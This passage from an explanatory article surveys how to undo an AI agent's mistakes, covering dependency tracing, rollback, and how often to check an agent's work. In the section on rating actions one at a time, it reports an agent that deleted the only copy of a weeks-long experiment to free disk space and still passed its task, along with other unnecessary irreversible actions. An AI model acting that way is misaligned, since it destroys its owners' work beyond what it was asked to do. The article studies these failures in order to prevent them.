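Replaying can also spread unnecessary changes. In one test, the attacker created an account called "eve" before the administrator created one for Alice. Linux numbers accounts in order, so without eve's account, Alice would have received a different number, and Retro would have had to replay everything she did. Kim and colleagues avoided this by having Retro try to reuse Alice's old number first. The shop's agent could have the same problem if it reissued invoices and the accounting program gave them all new numbers.

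*Ancora* (2025) describes a more recent system that uses a similar graph to repair web applications after an attack. The system handles some parts of the file system differently from others, because saving every change to every file would use too many resources.

### Tracing an agent's memories and claims

Retro's comparison is hard to apply to a language model, because the model's input is its whole context. Correcting one price changes that input, so every later call to the model would count as affected. An agent system needs a more detailed record of what each step relied on.

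*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents with long-term memory that records the identifiers of the memories, tool results and earlier claims behind each new claim or plan. The system turns these records into a graph. Once somebody has identified a faulty memory, the system uses the graph to find everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. It doesn't count a step as dependent just because it came later, so unrelated work is left out.

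The system then keeps any collected claim or plan if at least one piece of its direct evidence came from outside the collected set. For example, it could keep a claim that cites both a faulty memory and an unaffected tool result. A step kept this way can't count as support for another, which prevents two affected steps from being kept only because they support each other. Finally, the system deletes the faulty memories and repeats only the affected steps that may influence the final answer.

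The check for support is deliberately lenient. If a travel plan sets both a destination and a budget, one good source for the destination is enough to keep the whole plan, even if the budget came from the faulty memory.

Wang, Yu and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on 150 made-up cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They planted memories that were corrupted, out of date, about the wrong user or badly summarized, and identified the faulty memories for each repair method. A repair counted as successful if the new final answer contained all the required facts and none of the false ones. They then gave the repaired memory to a fresh agent and repeated the last request to see whether the failure came back.

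The table compares the system with three alternatives. The last column is the share of cases that recovered multiplied by the share of those that didn't fail again, a rough estimate of how many repairs lasted.

| Method | Recovered | Failed again | Model calls per case | Recovered and lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace and replay selectively | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 | 63% |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 | 68% |
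| Trace, but replay nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 | 78% |
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 | 33% |

Selective replay corrected the most answers and needed 41.8% fewer model calls than letting a language model choose what to redo, but by the rough estimate, fewer of its repairs lasted. Replaying nearly everything gave the most lasting repairs but took over four times as many calls. Selective replay used the fewest calls per lasting repair, about 9, compared with 14 for the language model's plan and 31 for replaying nearly everything. An owner who needs one correct answer would probably prefer selective replay, while an owner whose agent will use the same memory for months might choose to replay nearly everything.

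Most of the recurring failures involved out-of-date memories, and 78.1% of the recovered cases of this type failed again. A likely reason is that deleting an old memory doesn't supply the new one. Suppose a customer switched from economy to business class, but the agent never saved the change. If the repair only deletes the economy preference, a fresh agent still won't know about business class.

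Removing the check for independent support raised recovery slightly, to 88.0%, but the system then deleted or disabled 1.4% of the good memories instead of none and made 14% more model calls. The check may therefore keep some steps that should be removed.

These cases barely tested the repair of one memory derived from another. The system found 143 derived memories that might have needed repair, but classified 141 of them as having trusted support. In a separate set of 50 tasks adapted from another benchmark, most with several faulty memories, the system recovered 68.0% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the next best method. Failures also recurred much less often in this set, in 5.9% of recovered cases.

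The graph also relies on the model's citations. The agent's instructions require it to cite the evidence for each claim, but an old price in its context could influence a claim without being cited, and the system would then miss the dependency.

### Rebuilding summaries and saved procedures

An agent's memory can contain summaries, saved tool results and learned procedures, many of them built from one another. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to these items after somebody deletes or corrects a source, or after a tool they use changes. In six existing memory systems, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available to the agent. At least 92.4% of the agent's later actions used outdated information. The six systems were not designed to trace such effects, so these results are best read as showing what happens without tracing.

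MemoRepair first withdraws every item that came from the changed source. It then rebuilds what it can and returns each item to use only after it passes a set of checks. Without the withdrawal, a repair would take about half as long, but agents could keep using the bad items in the meantime. In the Kubernetes cluster with the faulty canary, for example, agent B copied the wrong image while agent A was still repairing the deployments.

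Undoing has to start with the descendants, but rebuilding goes in the opposite direction, because a new monthly summary may need corrected weekly summaries. MemoRepair therefore has to decide which rebuilds are worth their cost, including the cost of anything they need first. It chooses the items that maximize

Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)xᵢ, with xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever item i needs item j

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system rebuilds item i and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the item's value, cᵢ is the cost of rebuilding it, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. The condition stops the system from rebuilding the monthly summary without the weekly ones. A standard algorithm finds the best choice exactly. In all six tests, it restored more items at a lower cost than a simpler method that favored items with the highest value relative to cost.

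Withdrawing the affected items cut the share still in use to zero, which follows from the design if the system has a complete record of which items came from which. Restoring them was much harder. Even when Zhao, Dai and colleagues tried every repair that could be run, only 5.5% to 48.8% of the repair candidates passed the checks and returned to use. MemoRepair restored over 90% as many items as trying every repair did, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

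The lowest figure came from deletions in long tasks, where most of the affected items couldn't be rebuilt because they needed the deleted source as an input. The shop is in a better position because the supplier's list still exists, and the agent can read it again with the right currency. If the list had disappeared from the supplier's website, the owner could identify every affected price but would have no source for the correct ones.

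### Different repairs for different kinds of descendants

Tracing produces a list of affected items, but they don't all need the same treatment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, give the example of a support agent that looks up an order, gets a corrupted result and wrongly concludes that the order qualifies for a refund. When somebody withdraws that conclusion, MemTX finds everything recorded as coming from it and applies a different repair to each type:

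| What came from the mistake | What MemTX does |
|---|---|
| Another belief | cancels it permanently |
| A summary or customer profile | sets it aside so that somebody can rebuild it from good sources |
| A reversible tool action | records that the action needs compensation |
| An irreversible tool action | records it as an effect that has escaped |

Li and colleagues had a program check about 5.5 million possible states of a small version of MemTX. The checks exposed a bug that had caused MemTX to miss some descendants when a transaction was canceled. In the final version, every recorded descendant received the right treatment. This guarantee covers only MemTX's records. When a reversible action needs to be undone, MemTX records that a compensating action is needed but doesn't carry it out. It also won't find a summary based on the bad conclusion if nobody recorded the connection.

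### Missed links and false links

A tracing system can miss a real dependency, such as the catalogue's use of the price list, and leave the wrong prices in the catalogue. It can also record a false one, such as a link between the logo and the price list, in which case the owner loses a good logo.

It is hard to reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Taser, the system that Kim and colleagues compared with Retro, had four settings, each ignoring more kinds of links than the one before. The table shows how each setting performed on the six attacks.

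| Links that Taser followed | Attacks where it undid legitimate work | Attacks where it missed part of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 6 | 0 |
| All except messages between programs | 5 | 0 |
| Also ignoring file names and attributes | 2 | 1 |
| Also ignoring file contents | 0 | 4 |

No setting handled all six attacks correctly. Retro did, by following the links and then testing whether each one had made a difference.

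If the system misses a single link, it also misses whatever lies beyond that link, which can include many affected items. Zhao, Dai and colleagues measured this by randomly deleting a small share of the links in MemoRepair's records.

| Links deleted | Affected items still in use |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

A simple model comes close to these figures. If the system misses each link with probability p, its chance of finding an item k links away is (1−p)ᵏ. With k set to 19, the model predicts that 9%, 17%, 32% and 62% of the affected items would remain in use. The real graphs contain chains of different lengths, so 19 is only a rough summary. But the model suggests that longer runs need more accurate records. With 1% of links missing, the system would find 90% of items ten links away but only 37% of items 100 links away.

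False links also compound. Suppose each step in a 1,000-step run actually uses one earlier step, but the record adds a false link for every real one. Under the random model described earlier, the owner would undo about six times as many steps as necessary.

Which error is worse depends on the step. Recalculating a correct price wastes a little computing time, so for the shop's internal records it makes sense to err toward tracing too much. Telling customers to ignore correct invoices could confuse them and delay payment, so the owner should check more carefully before retracting an emailed invoice.

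### Recording dependencies before anything goes wrong

All of these systems need somebody to record the dependencies while the agent is working, because the information may be gone afterward, as with the agent's note that mixed good and bad orders.

Few agent systems can do this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offered any form of rollback. Those 27 include restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and reversing an effect on the outside world, which is the hardest and rarest of the three. The survey is not a complete count of the field, but its searches deliberately looked for work on rollback and related topics, so selection bias would probably have made rollback look more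 common than it is.

Ding and colleagues also report that none of the 435 works measured how well recovery worked or what resources it required after stored information had gone bad. MemoRepair, which the survey discusses, seems to be a near exception because it measures both for items in memory, but it doesn't measure the repair of actions an agent has already taken.

Keeping detailed records takes computing time and storage. Retro slowed computers by 35% to 127% when it had no spare processor to use, and it produced between 4 and 150 gigabytes of logs a day. The records can also create privacy problems. If nobody can alter the log, the shop can't fully honor a customer's request to delete their data, because the log may still contain it.

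The records also take up space, so somebody eventually has to delete them. Kim and colleagues estimate that a two-terabyte disk could hold about a year of Retro's logs for a website that handles conference papers, but only about two weeks for the busiest computers they tested. If the owner of such a computer discovers a mistake after three weeks, Retro no longer has the logs needed to undo it.

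## Can the agent itself judge which later steps to keep?

Tracing depends on records that few agent systems keep. A language model might manage without some of them, because it can read its own history and work out why it took each step. Suppose the shop's owner tells the agent after step 5 that the supplier's list was in euros. The agent could correct the catalogue prices and the invoices without returning the shop to an earlier state. It could also see that the 20% discount and the logo don't depend on the currency, and leave them alone.

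The best argument for this approach is that the agent could identify steps that resulted from the mistake even when no data connects them to it. For example, a program that follows data would keep the 10% price increase in the price file, but an agent that remembers adding it to make up for low profits could remove it.

### How CoAgent divides the work

Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent around this ability, for agents that work on the same files or servers at the same time. They want the final result to match what the agents would have produced by running one after another. The usual database methods, which make one transaction wait for another or cancel one and start it again, are expensive when a single task takes minutes. CoAgent lets every agent keep working and deals with conflicts as they appear:

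1. Before the agents start, the system puts them in a fixed order, say A before B.
2. When A reads something, the system hides any changes B has made to it. B can see A's changes.
3. If A changes something B has already read, the system adds a message with the new value to B's context.
4. B decides whether its plan relied on the old value. If so, B corrects only the steps that used it. If not, B carries on.
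5. If A writes to an item after B has written to it, the system puts the two writes in the right order itself, using saved inverses where it needs them and no language model.

B has to wait until A has finished before using a tool that has no inverse, such as one that sends email.

The fixed order prevents an endless exchange of corrections. Suppose agent A has to set x to half of y, while agent B has to set y to half of x. If each agent reacted to the other's changes, every correction would trigger another one. In CoAgent only B reacts to A, so B halves y once more and stops.

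Lyu and colleagues prove that the result matches the fixed order, but the proof assumes that B judges every message correctly and corrects exactly the right steps. They tested CoAgent on ten pairs of conflicting tasks, with ten trials of each. Compared with running the agents one at a time, CoAgent reached an acceptable final state about 5% less often, was 1.4 times as fast and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Canceling and retrying was slower than running one agent at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Locks, which make agents wait for each other, saved almost no time because the agents often deadlocked, each waiting for the other. In the Kubernetes case, the agent that had copied the faulty image corrected its copy 6.4 seconds after the image changed, while canceling and redoing its work took about 29 seconds.

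In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a message and misjudged whether it mattered. That is a good result for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, but a longer repair gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. If a repair needed 20 judgments, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the agent would get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

These conflicts are also easier than the shop's mistake. The system has a record of what changed, which agent had read it and what the new value is. The histories are also short. The two Kubernetes tasks took 50 seconds when one agent followed the other. An agent repairing a long run has to find the affected steps among hundreds. It may also keep its false belief even after a warning, as agents did in the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined. *STALE* (2026) tested whether models notice that a memory is out of date and then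 act on the new information. The best model got 55.2% of the answers right, and models often found the new evidence without acting on it.

### Why looking at one step isn't enough

An agent could go through its history and decide whether to keep each step. Chowdhury (2026) studied this method in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, for a related situation where a user changes their mind partway through a task. The agent can keep, patch or discard each result it already has.

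Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then filtered them by rating. If the user asks it to check the reviews as well, all three results are still valid. If the user no longer wants a fancy hotel, the agent can drop the rating filter and keep the rest. But if the user now wants to stay near the airport, the results of both filters are out of date. The user's wishes about ratings haven't changed, but the agent applied them to the wrong list of hotels.

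Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule based on one step alone can be both safe, meaning it never reuses an outdated result, and as efficient as possible. The proof compares two cases. In both, step B uses the result of step A, and the user changes condition c. The agent took step B to meet a different condition, d.

| | Condition behind step A | A's result after c changes | B's result after c changes |
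|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | d | still good | still good |
| Case 2 | c | outdated | outdated, because it used A's |

A rule that looks only at step B can check only condition d, which hasn't changed, so it must give the same answer in both cases. Keeping B reuses an outdated result in case 2, while patching or discarding it wastes work in case 1. Step 5 of the shop's run has the same problem, because the instructions for generating invoices look equally sound whether or not the prices came from the misread list.

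The proof covers only rules that don't know what happened to a step's inputs. An agent with its whole history in context could look this up. Chowdhury shows that a rule can be safe and require the least work if it also knows whether the results each step used directly are still good. It is not yet known whether language models use that information reliably.

### Asking once what has changed

Chowdhury tested three ways of using a language model to judge which later steps to keep, on 188 small artificial plans. In the table, 0% means the method saved nothing compared with restarting, and 100% means it saved as much as possible. The number in brackets is how many outdated results the model wrongly reused.

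| Model | Judges each step alone | Judges each step, knowing the state of its inputs | Says once what changed, and a program does the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% (30) | 52% (2) | 100% (0) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% (0) | 60% (17) | 100% (0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% (1) | 15% (0) | 100% (0) |

Telling the models about each step's inputs helped, but they still missed much of the possible saving. They did far better when they answered a single question about the change and a program then worked out the consequences step by step.

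The pattern was similar on CostBench, a set of travel-planning tasks in which each tool call has a price. Over 1,080 cases, keeping the right results cost 67.95 on average, compared with 119.15 for restarting. Keeping everything gave a correct plan in only 67% of cases. GPT-4o, judging one step at a time, never reused an outdated result, but it discarded so much good work that it achieved only 44% of the possible savings. When it only had to decide whether the user wanted something different or a more or less detailed plan, it achieved all the savings with standard wording and 90% with looser wording. Its mistakes all came from the ambiguous request "that's more than I need", and they led it to discard good work rather than keep bad work.

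Judging each step separately worked well on another benchmark, STT-Arena, where GPT-4o achieved 98.5% of the possible savings and reused an outdated result in only one of 150 cases. Each task there was a checklist, so changing one item may have affected few others. The GPT-4o models date from 2024, and newer models may follow long chains of dependencies better.

Still, other work suggests the same. *PACMI* (2026), which deals with outdated memories, has a language model judge how new evidence relates to an old memory but limits the model's answer with fixed rules. In the tests of memory repair by Wang, Yu and colleagues, recorded links also did better than a language model's own repair plan, with 68% against 26% on the harder set of tasks.

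### From a changed wish to a mistake

Chowdhury's proof also applies to mistakes, because it doesn't depend on why an input is invalid. The single question probably works for them too. "The list was in euros" identifies one thing that has changed, much as "I'd rather be near the airport" does, and a program can then work out which later steps to redo.

But a user who changes their mind says so, whereas somebody has to discover a mistake and trace it back to step 1. Chowdhury's tests begin after this work is done. They also let the agent discard an old result without having to reverse any effects. The agent can ignore an old list of hotels, but the shop's customers still have their invoices. Chowdhury says the method doesn't cover tools with lasting side effects.

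The program also needs a record of the condition behind each step, or it has to treat the step as dependent on everything. It would remove the 10% price increase only if the agent had recorded low profits as the reason. An agent's understanding of its own reasons is therefore most useful if it writes them down when it acts, so it doesn't have to reconstruct them later from a long history.

### Rewinding the work but keeping the lesson

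An agent can also discard all the later steps and remember only what it learned, so it doesn't have to decide which ones to keep. *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to check each action and step back when it finds a wrong one. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) rewinds less often and keeps more information when it does.

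Their system saves the environment and the agent's context before every action. A reviewer, which uses the same language model as the agent, checks the run whenever the agent asks to go back, and otherwise every four to eight steps. If the reviewer decides the attempt is no longer worth continuing, the system looks for the latest saved point from which the agent can avoid the problem, and restores both the environment and the context to that point.

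A separate memory survives the rewind. It holds the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the last one failed. It leaves out the agent's current situation, because the rewind changes that.

In one simulated household task, the agent had to put a soap bottle in the toilet but put a spray bottle there instead. The system went back to a point before the agent picked up the spray bottle. The agent still remembered what was in the three cabinets it had searched, so it tried the countertop next and found the soap bottle.

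Yu and colleagues also tested rewinding and remembering separately. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3 on 271 simulated science tasks:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No recovery | 67.9% |
| Keep the lesson, don't rewind | 70.5% |
| Rewind, don't keep the lesson | 69.4% |
| Rewind and keep the lesson | 76.8% |

Each part helped a little, and the two together helped much more. But with the smallest of the three models tested, the combination was only about one to three points better than either part alone. Averaged over three benchmarks, the full system beat the best of the main alternatives by 3.0 to 6.6 points, depending on the model.

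Rewinding too readily can do harm. On the science tasks, Yu and colleagues' system rewound about once per task, while the method from Li, Chen and colleagues rewound about three times. With two of the three models, that method had a lower average success rate than an agent with no recovery, although its developers had reported clear improvements in their own tests.

A false lesson can also stay in memory after a rewind. In another household task, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It first picked up a hand towel, which filled its only hand. When it then tried to pick up the cloth, the simulator returned "Nothing happens", and the system recorded that nobody could pick up the cloth. On the fourth rewind, the system finally went back to the start, when the agent's hand was empty. The agent picked up the towel again, with the advice against the cloth still in memory, and ran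 out of steps without finishing the task.

### Patching forward against going back

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rewinding with letting an agent try to repair its own work, which neither household example did. It used GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks. In both versions, the agent learned which requirement it had failed first and could try again. It completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only continue from where it was, and 87.8% when it could also return its files and context to an earlier point and keep notes on what had gone wrong. The difference was small on tasks with short runs and much larger on those with longer runs.

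They then took 50 runs in which an agent had got stuck and made two copies of each. Both copies received the same advice to try something different, but one continued forward and the other was rewound. Continuing forward rescued 8% of the runs, and rewinding rescued 30%.

Patching can fail even when the agent understands its mistake. In one case, the agent had to repair a software library and preserve six deliberately damaged test files. It repaired the library, then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid ones. The agent that continued forward made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals, whose contents were gone. The agent that could rewind went back to just before it ran the program, which restored the six files and kept the repaired library.

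These results are strong evidence against relying on forward repair alone, but the tasks suit rewinding. Many involve operations that the tasks' tools can't reverse, such as deleting a database column. The agents also worked in private folders, so a rewind couldn't erase anyone else's changes. Every task could be solved without going back, but an agent that had already destroyed something it needed might no longer be able to solve it that way.

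### Keeping the shop but clearing the agent's context

An agent that patches forward doesn't have to keep its old context. In 120 runs on STT-Arena with GPT-5, Chowdhury kept the environment as it was after the user's wishes changed and varied what the agent remembered. The pass rate was 0.11 with the full message history, no better than restarting, and 0.52 with a fresh context that described only what had been done and what remained.

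Zhuang and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result. When they rewound the agent's context but not its files, its success rate was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% when they never rewound. This is probably because the restored context described an earlier version of the files, so the agent relied on outdated information. Chowdhury's fresh context described the files' current state.

For the shop, this suggests starting the repair with a short, accurate account of the current state instead of a history full of wrong prices. But clearing the history also removes the agent's reasons for its decisions, such as the low profits behind the price increase, unless the account includes them. Whoever writes the account also has to decide which earlier work is still good.

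### When is patching cheaper?

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, treats this as a question of how far the damage has spread. Let d be the share of the plan that the damage affects, including everything that depends on the broken steps. Patching is better than making a new plan if

[c_P − c_R(d)] − Δ(d) + σn[δ_P − δ_R(d)] > 0

Here c_P is the cost of making a new plan, c_R(d) is the cost of patching the old one, and Δ(d) is how much worse the patched plan is. The number of steps is n, δ_P and δ_R(d) are the amounts of change per step from replanning and patching, and σ is the cost of each change to other people who were relying on the old plan.

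Suppose making a new plan for a 100-step task takes 100 units of work, patching the old one takes two units per affected step, and both plans are equally good. If nobody else relies on the plan, patching takes less work when fewer than 50 steps are affected. Now suppose that every changed step also creates one unit of work for other people, and that a new plan changes all 100 steps. The new plan then takes 200 units in total and patching takes three per affected step, so patching takes less work for up to 66 affected steps.

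A chain reaches such a limit quickly because one mistake affects about half of its steps on average. If the same work consists of ten separate chains, Tewari estimates that about ten times as many steps can break before a new plan becomes the better choice. Patches can also build on one another and make later changes harder, so an agent that has patched a plan many times may do better to start again.

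Tewari checked the results with computer calculations, not with real agents. The model also compares ways of finishing the task from its current state, so it leaves out the work of reversing what the agent has already done. That work hardly matters if a checkpoint can restore everything in seconds, but it usually favors patching if the owner has to reverse each step by hand.

In tests on travel plans, patching preserved most of the plan when the damage was small. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues canceled a flight, hotel or attraction in each of 500 plans, 125 of which had no valid fix. Successful patches changed about one item and kept 92% of the plan, while making a new plan changed 6.6 items and kept 65%.

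The best patching method there was a program that used no language model. It tried to replace the smallest part of the plan containing the canceled item and widened the repair only if that failed. It handled 96.8% of the cases correctly, almost matching the best replanning method's 97.0%. Language models that edited the plans directly handled between 67.0% and 88.6% correctly.

Patching works badly when nobody knows where the fault is or when it spans the whole plan. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) examined 51 faulty plans written by GPT-3.5. It reports that GPT-5.4 rescued almost none of them by picking out a faulty part and correcting it, and that feedback on the whole plan worked better but also failed on one of the four types of task.

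After step 8, the shop's owner has good reasons to patch. They know exactly what went wrong, the correct currency is available, and a rewind would erase the orders customers have placed since. The agent can state what changed, a program can follow the recorded dependencies, and the agent can then look for decisions, such as the price increase, that the record doesn't explain. If the agent were instead working on a private copy of the catalogue and had already failed several times to fix prices that looked wrong, the owner would probably do better to return to the last good checkpoint and tell the agent what it had tried.

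## When do rising undo costs stop an agent's errors from being low-stakes?

An agent doesn't have to be right every time if people can correct its errors before they do much harm. *Low stakes alignment* (2021), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions and care only about its average behavior over long periods. These periods must be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system, so that if the system starts to behave badly, its developers can change its behavior before anything irreversibly bad happens.

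Christiano wanted to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of preventing rare catastrophic failures. In a low-stakes setting, a system may handle unfamiliar cases badly at first, but its developers can train it on them as they arise, and the total loss stays small.

### What counts as the stakes of one decision?

In the formal version, an AI makes T decisions in a row. U[t](y) is the expected value of the outcome if the AI gives output y at time t and behaves well at every later time. Two numbers set the stakes:

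- ρ is the most that any single decision can change this value.
- k is the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining can take a decision into account.

Their product, ρk, is the most damage the AI can do before retraining corrects it. The goal is for the AI's total value to fall short of a well-behaved AI's by at most about ρk√T, or about ρk/√T per decision, which becomes negligible in a long deployment. But the guarantee is of little use unless ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

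For a single run, k could be the number of steps before somebody corrects an error, and ρ the harm one step can do. This is only an analogy, because retraining changes what an AI does next but doesn't undo its past actions. In both cases, though, the stakes stay low only if correction is quick and easy.

Step 1 of the shop's run was easy to reverse at first, but U[t] covers everything that follows. An agent that misread the list and then behaved well would still set the wrong prices and email the invoices, unless it noticed the mistake. The whole loss therefore counts against step 1, so its stakes depend on what the agent builds on it and how soon somebody notices the mistake.

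Christiano shows that losses measured this way add up to the total loss. The definition therefore allows the work of undoing an error to grow faster than the run, but this growth makes ρ larger. In a chain where each step takes one unit of work to undo, undoing an error in step 1 takes one unit if somebody notices it immediately and 1,000 units if they notice it after step 1,000.

### Why rating actions one at a time can mislead

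Ratings of single actions, such as Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, leave out what the agent later builds on each action. An action's stakes can also depend on work that existed before it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks of computation. The agent still passed its task. Across 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science, the researchers flagged 65 unsafe actions, of which none was necessary for the task and 75% were irreversible.

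Keeping every decision small doesn't guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. The situation could still deteriorate if people couldn't understand the pieces. In the formula, ρ would be small but k would have no limit, because nobody would know that anything needed correcting.

### Why the loss from one error can stay bounded

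An agent's owner can partly control how much later work depends on an error. Module boundaries limit how far the error spreads, holding back irreversible actions keeps earlier steps reversible, and regular checks limit how long the error goes unnoticed. If somebody checks every 20 steps and finds every error, no error can spoil more than 20 steps of work, however long the run is.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes an August 2026 run in which dozens of AI agents spent 11 days writing a computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems, and a single false one could have invalidated everything built on it. But a program called Lean checked each proof, which stopped faulty reasoning from spreading.

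Agents could still have wasted days trying to prove something false. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents therefore usually checked that a new statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. Checking alone wasn't enough. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, and the successful run kept a shared graph of which theorems depended on which.

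Few tasks have a checker as strict and easy to run as Lean. If a check takes a person's time, the owner has to decide how often checking is worth that time.

### How often should the owner check?

Suppose each step uses the one before it, is wrong with a small probability p, and takes one unit of work to undo. A check costs C units, and the owner makes one every L steps. Checking then costs C/L per step. An error is equally likely anywhere in the interval, so the owner has to undo about L/2 steps on average when the next check finds it. That adds pL/2 per step, for a total of

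C/L + pL/2

Longer intervals reduce the cost of checking but increase the cost of undoing. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, at C/L² = p/2, which gives

L = √(2C/p)

If a check costs two units and 1% of steps are wrong, the best interval is 20 steps.

| Steps between checks | Checking, per step | Undoing, per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.425 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
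| 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Having some checks matters much more than getting the interval exactly right, since halving or doubling the best interval adds only a quarter to the total work. Over a 1,000-step chain, checking every 20 steps takes about 200 units of work, including the undoing. With a single check at the end, the owner can expect to undo 901 steps. Regular checks also keep the work per step from depending on the length of the run, so the total is roughly additive even in a chain.

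The formula comes from *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974), which asks how often a long computer job should save its work in case of a crash. The best interval is the square root of (2 × the time a save takes × the average time between failures). For an IBM computer that failed about once every 14.7 hours and took 15 seconds to save, this came to 21 minutes.

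Young assumed that people notice a failure almost as soon as it happens, so a crash loses the work done since the last save. An agent's hidden error instead loses the work done between the error and the next check. Both losses average half an interval, so the formulas match. But the agent's owner also has to work out which step was wrong. If they can tell only that something in the interval is wrong, they must go back to the previous check and lose all L steps. The best interval then falls to √(C/p), or 14 steps, and the overhead rises to 0.28 per step.

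### Do checks find every error?

Recent tests suggest that models often fail to identify mistakes or recognize when a run is past recovery, although the formula assumes that they can. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each run. The highest success rates were 26.8% on programming runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs, although a small model trained for the task did better. Zhao, Li and colleagues had a model read the beginning of each run and judge whether the run was already past recovery. It recognized 18.2% of such cases when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. Newer models may do better at both tasks.

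People miss errors too. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), eight people reviewed agents' work in 40 trials and failed to identify an error in five of them. In three of those five, the person noticed that the result looked wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

If each check catches an error with probability c, the agent builds on it for an average of (1−c)/c further intervals. The cost per step becomes

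C/L + pL(1/c − 1/2)

With c at 28.8%, the best interval is eight steps and the cost is 0.49 per step. This is more than twice the cost with perfect checks, but the total still grows only in proportion to the length of the run. Checking more often can therefore make up for unreliable checks, as long as each check has an independent chance of finding the error.

Checking more often doesn't help with errors that the checks can't detect. Suppose the checks never catch one error in five, perhaps because they test only that each price is a positive number. Then 0.2% of steps contain an error that nobody finds until the end. In a 1,000-step chain, these errors alone would leave the owner with about 568 steps to undo. That is well over half as many as all the errors would cause with no checks along the way. The owner would do better to add a different kind of check than to repeat the same one more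 often.

Comparing the agent's beliefs with what it has already seen might help. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that 72% of the failed runs they studied contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. They estimate that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the problem in 74% of all the runs. They didn't test such a reviewer, and one might catch fewer problems in practice.

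### Should the intervals all be the same length?

Equal intervals make sense if every step is equally likely to be wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that a programming agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of these later errors result from earlier ones, so undoing the first error would remove them. Even so, an agent that has just made an error probably needs closer supervision.

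*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 programming tasks. An agent first worked alone, then tried the tasks again with a second model advising it every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. On the 155 tasks the agent had failed alone, its success rate was 23.9% with advice every 3 steps and 14.2% with advice every 15. On the tasks it had solved alone, the rate stayed above 88% at every interval, so frequent advice on those tasks mostly used extra tokens.

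Some of the failed tasks would probably have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, but chance doesn't explain why agents succeeded less often when checks were rarer. This might be because the adviser used a stronger model than the agent, so more frequent checks also meant more expert help. Wang, Ye and colleagues then built a monitor that checks less often while a run is going well and more often after a serious problem. With this monitor, two different agents solved 76 and 47 more of the 300 tasks than they did unsupervised.

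An owner who knows which steps are risky can plan the checks around them. Zhou and colleagues calculate the best places for checks from each step's chance of success, the time people need to confirm results and diagnose errors, and the time the agent needs to redo the work. In one five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the others 85 to 90%. Once the first step is verified, the best plan is to check after steps 2 and 3, then let the agent finish. In a study with 48 people, using this method to place checks during the task reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The tasks were simulations with planned errors, so the savings on real work could differ.

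### What if something irreversible happens between checks?

The formula also assumes that the owner can undo everything since the last check. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, about 15% of 20-step intervals will contain at least one. The owner could add a check just before each of these actions. At two units per check, this would add at most 0.016 units per step, or 8% of the total cost in the example, which is worthwhile if the checks find the errors that matter.

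Checking adds much more cost when an agent sends a customer a message every fifth step. A check before each message would add 0.4 units per step, twice the total cost in the original example. The software also has to recognize which actions need a check. A keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues identified by examining whole runs.

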